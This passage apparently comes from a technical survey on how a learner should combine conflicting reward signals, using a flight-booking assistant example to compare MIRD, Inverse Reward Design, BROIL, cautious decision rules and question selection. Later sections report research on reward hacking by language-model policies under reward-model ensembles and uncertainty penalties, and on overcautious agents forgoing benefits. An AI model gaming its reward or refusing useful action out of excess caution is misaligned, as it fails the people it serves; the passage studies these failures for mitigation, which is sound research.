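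Which source it rejects depends on the tails. If only the estimate from Alice's bookings has heavy tails (a Cauchy distribution with a scale of $1), the combined belief peaks at about $11.75, because a large error in the bookings is the most plausible explanation for the disagreement. If both estimates have the same heavy tails, the belief has two peaks, near $4 and $12, and $8 is about a fifth as plausible as either. An engineer who chooses the tails may therefore be choosing which source to trust. Gagnon (2021) studies heavy-tailed priors in regression, where the aim is to reduce the influence of prior information that conflicts with the data, but neither of Alice's records takes priority over the other in this way. O’Hagan and Pericchi also caution that the proofs do not cover models as complex as those in everyday use.

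*Multi-Sensor Data and Knowledge Fusion* (2020) describes covariance union, a rule engineers use to widen the estimate when they combine sensor readings. They choose a new mean and make the new variance at least as large as each source's variance plus the squared distance from that source's mean to the new one. For Alice, a new mean of $8 requires a variance of at least 1 + 4² = 17, or a standard deviation of about $4.10. Unlike the product, this belief becomes wider as the sources move apart.

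Two equally wide beliefs can treat the values between the sources very differently. If covariance union returns a Gaussian, $8 is the most plausible value. An equal mixture of the two original Gaussians has the same mean and standard deviation but gives values near $8 almost no probability. The mixture is suitable when one source is right, but if the truth may lie between them, the single wide Gaussian is a better fit.

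### Four requirements for the wider belief

Krasheninnikov and colleagues choose between such beliefs by asking what an agent will do with them. Their agent has to act before it knows the true reward, but can learn more along the way. A household robot should not have to find out how its owner wants the walls painted before it bakes a cake. It should, however, avoid actions that would prevent it from doing what the owner turns out to want. The inputs are two learned rewards, each a list of weights on features, and the output is a belief that should meet four requirements:

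- It should include every mixed reward, meaning one that takes each feature's weight from either source. This helps if each source has a few wrong weights and the errors are independent.
- It should include intermediate trade-offs, such as every value of an hour between $4 and $12. This matters most for a learner that will ask questions.
- It should preserve agreed behaviour. If both rewards lead the robot to use soap when washing dishes, the rest of the belief should too, and the robot need not ask about soap.
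- It should be balanced, so that rewards drawn from it lead to each source's behaviour about equally often.

The requirement about agreed behaviour has strong, medium and weak versions. The strong version applies to each feature separately, so it protects the soap even if the sources disagree about everything else. The medium version applies only when the two rewards lead to the same behaviour on every feature. The weak version applies only when all the mixed rewards also lead to that behaviour.

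Preserving the behaviour on which the sources agree lets the robot keep working, but it also commits the robot to any mistake the sources share. Including every mixed reward protects better against mistakes, but leaves the robot unsure about things on which the sources agree.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

The method Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes the behaviour that the two rewards produce instead of mixing their weights. To draw one reward from the belief, it does the following:

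1. Draw a mixing share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. Each one follows the first reward with probability b and the second reward otherwise.
3. Find a single reward that explains the whole set, as if one person had produced it.

Repeating these steps with new values of b produces a collection of rewards, which is the learner's belief. In the experiments, the distribution of b is weighted towards the extremes, with about 41% of draws below 0.1 or above 0.9, so many of the sampled rewards behave almost exactly like one source and the rest fall in between.

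The simulated agent in step 2 chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule, with a fixed β. Step 3 uses maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which finds a reward under which the same kind of agent would have the same average feature totals as the simulated set. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use this property to prove that every reward θ in the belief satisfies

F(θ) = α·F(θ₁) + (1 − α)·F(θ₂), with α between 0 and 1

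F(θ) is the list of average feature totals that result from following θ, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the two input rewards. If both inputs lead to the same total for some feature, such as the amount of soap used, every reward in the belief also leads to that total. MIRD therefore meets the strong version of the requirement about agreed behaviour. The proof assumes that the totals in the simulated set are an exact mix of the two sources, which a small set would only approximate.

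The true reward is also a set of weights on the features, so the true value of a mixed behaviour is the same mix of the two original values. If following the comparison reward would be worth 10 to Alice and following the demonstration reward would be worth 2, an α of 0.25 on the comparison reward gives 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. Following any reward in the belief is therefore guaranteed to be worth between 2 and 10 to her, so the worst case is no worse than if the agent picked one of the sources at random.

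The guarantee covers an agent that draws one reward from the belief and follows it with the same β. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have in mind an agent that maximises the average reward across the belief. That average may not be one of the rewards in the belief, and the theorem does not limit this agent's losses.

Alice's four flights show another limit, in a calculation that is not in the paper. The assistant books the 1-hour flight for $9 under the comparison reward and the 9-hour flight for $1 under the demonstration reward, so an even mix averages about $5 and 5 hours. No reward that treats both money and time as costs can reproduce those averages, because any such reward that ranked the two extreme flights equally would rank the $2 flight above both. With β at 1, MIRD instead infers a reward of about +2.3 for each dollar spent and each hour of travel. With only the four flights available,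 the assistant takes each extreme flight about half the time, as intended. If a 20-hour flight for $20 became available, the assistant would almost always take it, although both original rewards rank it last.

The theorem's guarantee therefore covers behaviour only in the environment where MIRD simulated it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that a learner that will act in a new environment needs a belief that includes the true reward itself. A reward can produce good behaviour in one environment and still be far from the true reward. The joint rewards that Baur and colleagues learned on three grid worlds led to near-optimal behaviour, yet their EPIC distances from the true reward were between 0.38 and 0.52.

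MIRD also gives the two middle flights almost no chance, so it would not help an assistant ask Alice about a compromise. Weighted averages of the two sets of weights would do better. If the share given to one set is equally likely to take any value, 46% of the averages favour the $2 flight and 22% favour the $6 flight. But the averages have the scale problem described earlier. MIRD largely avoids this problem when β is high, because multiplying a reward by a constant then hardly changes the behaviour.

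### Mixing the sources feature by feature

The MIRD-IF (independent features) variant changes only the simulation step, so that trajectories follow any of the mixed rewards, not just the two inputs. For Alice, the extra candidates have weights of (−1, −1) and (−9, −9), both of which favour the $2 flight, so a compromise becomes possible.

In exchange, MIRD-IF preserves agreed behaviour only in the weak sense. Its worst case now depends on the worst mixed reward, which may be worse than either input reward. The number of candidate rewards doubles with each feature whose weights conflict, so ten such features produce 1,024. Mixing weights one at a time also requires both input rewards to be on the same scale.

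Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared MIRD and MIRD-IF with five simpler methods:

| Method | Belief about the reward | Mixed rewards | Intermediate trade-offs | Agreed behaviour | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | One weighted sum of the inputs | No | No | Medium | No |
| Gaussian | Bell curve around their average | Yes | Yes | Not met | No |
| Averages of the inputs | Weighted averages with random shares | No | No | Medium | Roughly |
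| Averages of mixed rewards | Weighted averages with random shares | Yes | Yes | Weak | Roughly |
| Uniform points | Every mixed reward equally likely | Yes | No | Weak | Yes |
| MIRD | Rewards inferred from mixed behaviour | No | No | Strong | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | The same, using all mixed rewards | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes |

The Gaussian method again multiplies two bell curves, but the researchers set each input's standard deviation to 1, which is wide compared with weights between 0 and 3. The experiments therefore do not test the overconfidence that narrow curves would cause.

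### A planner that keeps its options open

To see how each belief affects behaviour, the researchers gave it to a planner adapted from an earlier method called attainable utility preservation. For each possible action, the planner calculates how much the action would reduce the agent's ability to pursue each reward in the belief, compared with doing nothing:

loss(s, a) = average over R of max[Q_R(s, wait) − Q_R(s, a), 0]

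It then chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − λ · loss(s, a)

Q_R(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s if R is the true reward, and Q(s, a) is its value for the agent's task. λ sets how strongly the agent protects its options. The original method subtracts the penalty from the reward, so an agent may refuse to start any plan that would eventually close off an option. Here the penalty applies only to the next action, so the agent can make progress on such a plan and stop just before the irreversible step.

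Suppose the agent has some dough, which it can turn into either a cake or avocado toast. Under half the rewards in its belief, the cake is worth 1 and the toast is worth nothing, and under the other half the values are reversed. Baking the cake now has an average value of 0.5, but it destroys a value of about 1 under the rewards for which only the toast has value. With λ at 1, the penalty cancels nearly all of the benefit. Waiting has no penalty and a value of 0.49 after a small discount for delay, because the planner assumes it can still bake on the next step. The agent therefore waits until it learns more about the reward.

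Because the loss is an average, an option supported by only a few rewards in the belief gets little protection. Planning for the worst reward in the belief would protect it more.

### The Cooking experiment

The researchers tested all seven beliefs in a small simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast, but it cannot undo any of these steps. The researchers ran each test with five random seeds and set λ to 1 except when studying its effect.

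In the main test, one reward gave cake a weight of 3 and toast 0, while the other gave toast 3 and cake 0. Both gave pasta a weight of 1. Combining the zero for cake from one source with the zero for toast from the other produces a mixed reward under which pasta is best. An agent that considers this reward a real possibility should keep the flour. The agent did so with MIRD-IF, the Gaussian method, uniform points and averages of mixed rewards.

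MIRD and averages of the inputs led the agent to make dough, which is useful for cake and toast but rules out pasta. The paper is inconsistent about the additive method. In one passage of the appendix the agent makes cake or toast, and in another it makes dough. The first passage is more likely to be correct, because a planner that is certain of one reward has no reason to preserve options.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues count keeping the flour as a success for the requirement about mixed rewards, but as a failure for the strong requirement about agreed behaviour. Neither input reward would lead an agent to make pasta, so under the strong requirement the agent should make dough. Because the two requirements call for opposite behaviour in the same setup, this experiment cannot show which method is better without an assumption about how the sources went wrong.

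If exactly one source is right about each disputed weight, every mixed reward implies one error about cake and one about toast. If errors occur independently and at the same rate in both sources, all four possibilities are equally likely, and the agent should protect pasta. If one source is wrong about both weights, only the two original rewards remain, and the agent should make dough. A wrong model of how people answer comparison questions could easily distort many weights together, which favours MIRD. A missing feature may distort only the one or two weights that stand in for it, which favours MIRD-IF.

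Another test checked whether the agent would act when its sources agreed. One reward, written by hand, gave cake a weight of 1. The other, inferred from a kitchen that already contained a cake someone had presumably made on purpose, gave it a weight of about 0.1. Every method except the Gaussian led the agent to bake another cake. The Gaussian belief about the weight had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which implies a 22% chance that cakes are bad, so the agent did not bake one.

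In the last test, one source's reward gave toast a weight of 1, and the other's gave cake a smaller weight, between 0.01 and 0.7. The researchers also varied λ between 0.01 and 5. The agent should still have made dough and stopped, but with the additive method it always went on to make toast. MIRD was least affected by the imbalance, followed by MIRD-IF. Of the four mixed rewards in this test, two favour toast, one favours cake and one values neither, so including them all shifts the belief towards toast.

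MIRD and MIRD-IF sometimes left the agent doing nothing instead of making dough. The cause is in the inference step, where a set of simulated trajectories that all make toast may produce a reward with negative weights on cake and dough instead of zero. The planner then avoids making dough. All-toast sets are common when sets are small, and with the distribution of b in these experiments, a MIRD set of ten trajectories would contain only toast trajectories about 18% of the time. The published results for this test give only the most common outcome of five runs at each setting, so they show the general pattern but not reliable failure rates.

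### From the toy kitchen to learned rewards

The Cooking experiment tests what an agent does with two conflicting rewards. It does not test conflict between demonstrations and comparisons, because the researchers wrote nearly all the input rewards by hand and inferred the remaining one from the state of the room. The kitchen is also small enough to list every situation, its rules are known, and the true reward is linear in the features. In a realistic task, sampling even one reward from MIRD's belief would require a full run of inverse reinforcement learning, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues say could take a prohibitive amount of computation.

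MIRD also does not account for how much evidence each input is based on. It takes one set of weights from each source, so it would produce the same belief whether Alice had answered 35 questions or 3,500, if the estimates were the same. Two noisy estimates of a single reward would therefore widen the belief when the learner should have combined them. Drawing the input rewards from the two ensembles described earlier might fix this, because uncertainty within each source would also enter the belief, but nobody appears to have tested it.

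Widening the belief about the reward does not help when both sources make the same mistake. If Alice's bookings and her comparison screen both omit the airport, both rewards may lead to the wrong one. Because MIRD strongly preserves behaviour that the two rewards agree on, every reward it draws will then repeat the error. MIRD-IF may repeat it too, since it has no feature for the airport and can only recombine the weights it receives.

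Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest replacing one of the input rewards with a policy learned by imitation. This is attractive for demonstrations because a policy can imitate well even when the reward learned alongside it is poor, as in the maze experiments of Gleave and colleagues. MIRD could simulate trajectories from such a policy and avoid relying on the faulty reward.

The researchers did not test whether a wider belief helps an agent learn by asking questions, and they name this test as the main task for future work. A limited search found no later study that tests MIRD in this way, extends it to neural networks, or applies it to real demonstrations and comparisons from the same people. Kaufmann and colleagues relate the problem to feedback from several people who disagree. That case differs because two people can both be right about what they want, so further questions need not lead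 to a single reward.

Recent work on larger models has kept the product rule. Baur and colleagues say it is important to understand when feedback types conflict, but their method represents the reward of each step with a single bell curve. The curve could represent uncertainty around a compromise between the two opposite rewards in Alice's records, but not the two rewards as separate possibilities.

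## Acting cautiously while the reward is contested

An assistant may have to book a flight before it knows which of Alice's two rewards is right. If the fares expire tonight, a planner that avoids committing to a flight doesn't help, because waiting would lose every flight. The assistant needs a rule for choosing while it still considers conflicting rewards possible.

### Four decision rules

Let V_R(a) be the value of option a if R is the true reward, and P(R) the probability of R under the assistant's belief. Four common rules are:

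- Best average: pick the option with the highest sum over R of P(R) · V_R(a).
- Best worst case: pick the option with the highest min over R of V_R(a).
- Smallest maximum regret: pick the option with the lowest max over R of [max over b of V_R(b) − V_R(a)], where b ranges over all the options.
- Best conditional value at risk (CVaR): pick the option with the highest average value over the worst share q of the belief, such as the worst 5%.

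A belief made of a few separate rewards may have no clean cut at 5%, so the general formula for CVaR uses a cutoff value c:

CVaR_q(a) = max over c of { c − E[max(c − V_R(a), 0)] / q }

E is the average over the belief. CVaR is the ordinary average when q is 1 and approaches the worst case as q approaches 0.

If Alice's two rewards are equally probable, the flights score as follows:

| Flight | Comparison reward | Demonstration reward | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
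|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 h | −82 | −18 | −50 | −82 | 64 |
| $2, 5 h | −47 | −23 | −35 | −47 | 29 |
| $6, 2 h | −24 | −56 | −40 | −56 | 38 |
| $9, 1 h | −18 | −82 | −50 | −82 | 64 |

Every rule picks the $2 flight, including CVaR for any q. The rules pick different flights when the assistant believes one reward is much more likely than the other. Suppose it gives the comparison reward a probability of 90%. The $9 flight now has the best average, at −24.4. The worst-case and regret rules don't use probabilities, so they still pick the $2 flight. CVaR with q at 20% picks the $6 flight. The worst 20% for that flight consists of a 10% chance of −56 and a 10% chance of −24, which average −40. The corresponding averages are −47 for the $2 flight and −50 for the $9 flight.

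With q at 5%, CVaR again selects the $2 flight, because each reward has a probability above 5% and so the worst 5% contains only the worse of the two. With only two possible rewards, CVaR at 5% is usually the same as the worst case.

### A common zero and a common scale

These results depend on numbers that Alice's feedback does not determine. Adding 40 to every value under the demonstration reward changes none of its preferences, and neither does multiplying every value by 0.25. But both changes affect what a cautious assistant books:

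| Change to the demonstration reward | Best average | Best worst case | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Add 40 | $2 | $6 | $2 |
| Multiply by 0.25 | $6 | $9 | $6 |

Adding 40 to the demonstration reward raises the $6 flight's value under that reward to −16, so its worst case is now −24, under the comparison reward. The $2 flight's worst case is still −47. The addition doesn't change regret, because regret compares values within one reward and the 40 cancels. The multiplication, however, reduces the $6 flight's regret under the demonstration reward from 38 to 9.5, while the $2 flight's regret under the comparison reward stays at 29.

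The worst-case rule therefore needs both a common zero and a common scale, while the regret and average rules need only a common scale. Feedback alone determines neither, because adding a constant to the rewards leaves the likelihoods unchanged, and a change in β can offset any change of scale. If a learner sets β to 1 for both sources, it will learn larger values from the more consistent source, which will then dominate the regrets.

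Even if both rewards are converted into a familiar unit, the choice of flight depends on which unit is used. In dollars, an hour costs Alice $9 under the comparison reward and about $0.11 under the demonstration reward, and the $6 flight has the smallest maximum regret. In hours, the $2 flight does. Dividing each reward's regrets by its range from best to worst removes the unit but, as before, makes the answer depend on which flights are listed.

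### Inverse Reward Design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, ran into the zero-point problem while working on rewards that engineers write by hand. Their robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. Its belief about the true weights w is

P(w given the written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β · w·φ) / Z(w)

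Here φ lists the average feature totals of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. β is the designer's assumed skill at writing rewards, and Z(w) corrects for rewards that make every behaviour look good.

The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid of dirt, grass and target squares. The designer writes a reward for training maps that are 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robot then faces maps that are 5% lava. Because the training maps contain no lava, a reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it explain the designer's choice equally well. The robot therefore remains as uncertain about lava as it was under its prior. It samples rewards from this belief and plans for the worst case among them, so it goes around the lava.

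In one variant, which is closer to a conflict between sources, two sensors agree about every square in training, but in the test one reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A robot that follows the written reward literally may head for the lava, while the cautious robot goes to the real target, where both sensors agree. Alice's assistant can't do the same, because her two rewards rank different flights highest.

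The method avoided lava reliably in these simple versions. In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements for each square and had no feature for lava. It still avoided lava when the designer's reward was a linear function of the measurements, but did worse when the reward depended on a classifier whose only classes were dirt, grass and target. These experiments all test one written reward in a new environment, with simulated designers and no demonstrations or comparisons from people.

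Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed that worst-case planning changes when every feature shifts by a constant, and concluded that a reward must be measured against a reference. They tried three references: the robot's starting state, the average feature totals from training, and a measure of the total reward available across all trajectories. The training averages worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps.

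A reference option fixes the zero for every reward, but it also biases the worst-case rule toward that option. Because the reference is worth zero under every reward, the rule will abandon it only for an alternative that is better under every reward. When two sources conflict outright, the choice of reference therefore determines which source the assistant follows. If the reference is Alice's usual booking, the $1 flight, the assistant books it because every other flight is worse under the demonstration reward. If the reference is the $9 flight, the assistant books that one instead.

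The researchers also compared taking the worst reward over a whole trajectory with taking the worst reward at each step. The stepwise version was substantially more robust, probably because a small sample of reward functions is more likely to contain a bad case for each kind of square than one function that is bad for all of them. But it can pick a route that scores lower than another under every reward function. Suppose route A scores −10 on the first leg and 0 on the second under one function, and the reverse under the other, while route B scores −7 on each leg under both. A is better under both functions, with a total of −10 against −14. The stepwise rule uses the worst score for each leg, which gives A a total of −20, so it picks B. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still lists both versions, along with the comparison to reference features, as ways to plan.

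### Robust imitation

Planning for the worst sampled reward has another weakness: a larger sample can only lower the worst case, so the agent becomes more timid as its belief is sampled more thoroughly. CVaR does not drift in this way. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine it with the average in a method called BROIL, which looks for the policy with the highest

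λ · average + (1 − λ) · CVaR_q

The user sets λ between 0 (pure caution) and 1 (no caution). In the lopsided example, with q at 20%, the assistant books the $6 flight if λ is below about 0.78 and the $9 flight if it is above.

BROIL also considers policies that choose at random, which can improve the worst case. If Alice's assistant takes the $2 flight with 57% probability and the $6 flight otherwise, the expected value is about −37 under either reward, compared with a worst case of −47 for the $2 flight alone. This guarantee applies to the average over many draws, since Alice gets only one flight on any given day.

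For small problems with known dynamics, standard linear programming finds the best policy. BROIL can handle thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the same objective to continuous tasks with unknown dynamics.

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a factory machine that ages through four stages. Doing nothing has a low average cost but occasionally a very high one, while replacing parts has a more predictable cost. They drew 2,000 rewards from a prior and set q at 1%. The policy never replaced parts with λ at 1, but with λ at 0 it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always did in the fourth. Policies with λ between 0 and 1 gave up a little average return for a large improvement in the tail.

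Their second test used one demonstration on a grid of white and red squares. The demonstrator stayed on white squares, but the path did not show how bad the red ones were or what to do in part of the grid. The researchers sampled 2,000 reward functions consistent with the demonstration, set q at 5%, and compared two versions of caution. The first used the agent's total reward. The second subtracted the demonstrator's reward from that total to measure how far the agent might fall short of the demonstrator. With λ at 0, the agent using the first version took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares might also be bad and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. The agent using the second version avoided red squares because the demonstrator had never entered one.

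The belief was identical in both cases, so only the choice of reference determined which route counted as safe. Using the demonstrator as the reference makes sense when demonstrations are the only evidence, but when two sources conflict, it would bias the decision towards the demonstrations, as the $1 flight did above. Brown and colleagues did not face that problem because they used a prior in one test and a single source in the other.

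### Penalising disagreement between reward models

Language model developers usually apply caution to the reward itself. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same simulated comparisons and tried three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and

mean − λ · variance

The researchers used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, and in some runs they reversed 25% of its labels to add noise. In best-of-n sampling, where the system writes n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, all three rules improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean eventually led to reward hacking, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not, even with 12,500 answers to choose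 from.

Reward hacking was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty, weighted 0.01, for moving away from the original model. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, which significantly reduced performance. This comparison favours caution about the reward over a stronger penalty on all change.

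Later results were less favourable to the minimum. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons and found it worse overall than the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. They also ran into the zero-point problem, because a minimum across models is meaningless unless the models share a zero for each prompt. They fixed this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

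This works well for models trained on the same pairs, but less well for two sources. If both of Alice's rewards are centred on the $1 and $9 flights, the worst-case rule picks the $2 flight. If her comparison questions covered only the $6 and $9 flights, the comparison reward would be centred on those, and the rule would pick the $6 flight. The variance penalty has the same weakness, since adding 40 to the demonstration reward makes any λ above about 0.005 move the choice from the $2 flight to the $6 flight.

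Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are cases or approximations of one formula:

cautious reward = −τ · ln E[exp(−R/τ)]

A large τ gives the mean, and a τ near zero gives the minimum. If the belief about the reward is a bell curve, the formula becomes mean − variance/(2τ). The weight on the variance is then tied to the penalty for moving away from the original model instead of being found by trial and error, although this link is a simplifying choice. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

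The bell-curve version is least suitable when the sources really conflict, because the belief then has two peaks. For the $1 flight, with values of −82 and −18 and τ at 10, the exact formula gives about −75. The bell-curve version gives −101, which is lower than either source's value. The variance is also hard to estimate. Hahami and colleagues put its relative error at about 71% for an ensemble of five.

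### Does uncertainty bound the error?

A penalty on uncertainty helps only if the reward tends to be wrong where the uncertainty is high. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states this as an explicit assumption: the average size of the reward error is at most f(σ_m, σ_h), where f rises with both arguments. σ_m is the spread of an ensemble of value estimates, and σ_h is the spread of several annotators' ratings. The agent picks the action with the highest

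score = μ / [1 + λ(0.5 · σ_m + 0.5 · σ_h)]

where μ is the ensemble's mean estimate and λ is 2.

Singha tested the method on grids with a goal worth 10 and traps that give a misleading reward of 4. Over the last 100 episodes on the largest grid, a standard learner visited traps about 4,290 times, while a learner using the method visited them 274 times, or 93.6% less often. In tests that removed one part at a time, measuring both kinds of uncertainty without discounting only reduced trap visits from 16.2 to 13.5. Discounting cut them to 4 when based on the ensemble's spread alone, 9 when based on the annotators' spread alone, and about zero when based on both.

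The experiment largely builds in the assumption it depends on, because its three simulated annotators disagree sharply exactly where the reward is misleading. One gives stable ratings near the true reward, one rates the traps as moderately attractive, and one gives the traps wildly varying ratings. If all three had rated the traps equally attractive, σ_h would have been zero there.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone cannot rule this case out, because any error that all judges share could equally well be a real difference in quality. Their formulas also show that judges who disagree less can have a less accurate average. If five judges have a shared error with a variance of 1 and individual errors with a variance of 0.1, their expected disagreement is 0.08 and the error of their average has a variance of 1.02. Five judges with no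 shared error and individual error variances of 2 disagree 20 times as much, but the error of their average has a variance of 0.4.

Singha's bound would hold if f included a large enough constant, since f need not be small when both spreads are zero. But low uncertainty would then no longer show that a reward is safe to pursue. The bound also allows high uncertainty where the reward is perfectly accurate, and the discount will suppress those rewards too.

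For Alice, the main difficulty is where the spread comes from. The ensemble for each of her sources can have little spread, so a penalty based on either ensemble would miss the conflict between the sources. If the assistant uses the spread between the two sources instead, more disagreement raises a flight's score, because the flights have negative values and dividing a negative number by a larger one brings it closer to zero. The scores for the four flights, from cheapest to most expensive, are about −1.1, −1.9, −1.7 and −1.1, so the highest scores go to the two flights the sources disagree about most. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score requires a positive μ, so it doesn't cover this case. The remedy is again to choose a zero point for the values.

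### What caution costs

The number of trap visits doesn't show how much performance the agent gave up, because an agent that never moved would make none. Singha's agent earned an average observed reward of 1.23, against 165.87 for the standard learner, but most of that difference is trap reward that the agent was meant to avoid. True return is a better measure. In a separate comparison, the agent's true return averaged −4.0 with discounting and −19.8 without, so discounting helped but still left the agent below zero. Training took two to three times as much computation. The exact sizes of these effects are somewhat uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports a remaining gap of 3.2 between observed and true return, although its figures of 9.1 and −4.0 imply 13.1, and it reports both 274 and 10 trap visits for the method on the same size of grid.

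Caution can also backfire in training. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found more reward hacking after more conservative initial training. However, they compared only three settings, and their measure was unstable. "Conservative" here also meant staying close to a reference model, not being cautious about uncertain rewards.

More generally, a cautious agent can miss out on benefits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. The stopped car may create a hazard by blocking traffic, and its passenger still needs to get somewhere.

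The flights show how this can happen even when both sources favour acting. The table leaves out the value of the trip itself. Suppose the trip is worth 45 to Alice under both rewards, and staying at home is worth 0. Flying is then better than staying at home under both rewards, since the $9 flight is worth 27 under the comparison reward and the $1 flight is worth 27 under the demonstration reward. But the flight with the best worst case, the $2 flight, is worth −2 under the comparison reward, so the worst-case rule keeps her at home. The regret rule does too, because staying at home has a regret of 27 under either reward and the $2 flight has a regret of 29 under the comparison reward. The best-average rule books the $2 flight, which is worth 10 on average. The random mix of the $2 and $6 flights is worth about 8 under either reward, so a cautious assistant that may randomise would also book.

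Staying at home looked safe here because it was worth the same under both rewards. If Alice would lose her job by missing the trip, staying at home should have a value far below zero, and the assistant can learn that only from feedback about not travelling. A starting-state reference sets the value of inaction to zero under every reward, which assumes that the value of staying at home is already known.

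How much an assistant gives up by being cautious also depends on the options. If all four flights are available and the assistant must book one, the $2 flight has a regret of 29 if the comparisons are right and 5 if the bookings are. It is the best choice on average when the probability of the comparison reward is between 12.5% and 59%, so a cautious assistant gives up nothing in that range. If only the $1 and $9 flights are left, each has a worst case of −82 and a maximum regret of 64. When the two rewards are equally likely, none of the four rules favors either flight, and the assistant has an even chance of losing the full 64 whichever it books.

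## Asking the person or a more reliable judge

The assistant could avoid that gamble by asking Alice before it books. It would need a question that she can answer reliably and whose answer distinguishes between her two rewards.

### Choosing a question

A common method scores each possible question by its expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average over R of H(answer given R)

H is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable the answer is. For a choice between two options, it is 1 when both are equally likely, 0.29 when one has a probability of 95%, and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward, because people answer inconsistently when two options are nearly equal. The best questions are therefore easy for the person to answer but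 have answers the learner can't predict.

Bıyık and colleagues show why the second term matters. An earlier method, volume removal, chooses questions only by how hard their answers are for the learner to predict, so a question that shows the person the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score. Information gain gives that question a score of zero. In tests with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot, participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order. They rated the information-gain questions significantly easier (p < 0.005).

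Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, calculate the gain from an ensemble of m reward networks:

gain = (1/m) · sum over members k and answers a of P_k(a) · log₂[P_k(a) / P̄(a)]

P_k(a) is the probability that member k gives to answer a under the Bradley-Terry formula, and P̄(a) is the average over all members. If half the members give the first option a 95% chance and the other half give it 5%, the gain is 0.71 bits. If every member gives the first option 50%, the answer is just as hard to predict, but the gain is zero. The formula therefore selects pairs on which each member is confident but the members disagree.

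Mehta and Losey simulated 500 people with different rewards. Each gave a robot arm one demonstration and answered ten comparison questions. The robot's final regret was significantly lower when it chose the questions by information gain than at random (p < 0.05). DemPref did even better when its model included all three features that the rewards depended on. When one feature was missing, DemPref got worse with more answers, because it treated answers about the missing feature as evidence about the other two.

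Mehta and Losey also ran a study in which 15 people each taught a real robot arm one of three tasks using four learning methods. Their method had lower regret than all three alternatives on one task, and lower regret than two of them on each of the other two tasks. But the study compared whole learning methods, so it does not show how much the choice of questions contributed.

### Aiming questions at the conflict

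Mehta and Losey train every member of their ensemble on the same pooled feedback. They turn each demonstration into comparisons between the person's trajectory and slightly altered copies, then add these to the person's actual answers. Disagreement among the members therefore reflects general uncertainty about the reward and can miss a conflict between the sources, as with Alice's pooled records.

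Pooling has a large effect on which questions the assistant asks. A pooled ensemble gives Alice's choice between a fast and a cheap flight a margin of 0.2 with a spread of 0.22, so the expected information gain from asking about it is only about 0.009 bits. Doubling both records would halve that gain. The assistant would probably ask about something else.

The criterion can be adapted by keeping the two sources separate. Let p_C be the average probability that the comparison ensemble gives to the first option, and p_D the average from the demonstration ensemble. If either source is equally likely to be right, the gain is

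gain = H((p_C + p_D)/2) − [H(p_C) + H(p_D)]/2

For Alice, p_C is 0.77 and p_D is 0.38, which gives a gain of about 0.12 bits, 13 times the pooled figure. More data in the same proportions would not reduce this gain.

The learner should also consider only pairs that the two rewards rank in opposite order. If the sources gave the fast flight probabilities of 95% and 60%, the gain would be 0.14 bits, higher than for the contested pair, but the answer would be unlikely to change the booking because both sources would already favor the fast flight. Mehta and Losey did not test this adapted version, and in their simulations all of a person's feedback came from one reward.

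### Asking for the reason

The figure of 0.12 bits holds only if Alice's next answer reflects whichever reward is correct, and it may not if her comparison answers are biased. Suppose she chooses fast flights on the screen because the price doesn't feel real. She will then choose the fast flight about 77% of the time on the next question too, even if her bookings show what she really wants, so another comparison provides no information about which source is right.

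A learner that ignores this possibility will still become more confident. If Alice chooses the fast flight in eight of ten new answers, the adapted model will favour the comparison reward by about 40 to 1. Asking her to make ten more bookings could produce equally misleading confidence in the demonstration reward. In both cases, the learner has collected more feedback from only one of the disagreeing sources.

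Asking the person for another comparison helps when the learner knows that only the demonstrations are biased. Mehta and Losey give the example of a person who can't reach the far side of a table. Every demonstration stops short, but the person can still compare two trajectories that reach it. Mehta and Losey leave the question of how to find out which kind of feedback is biased to future work.

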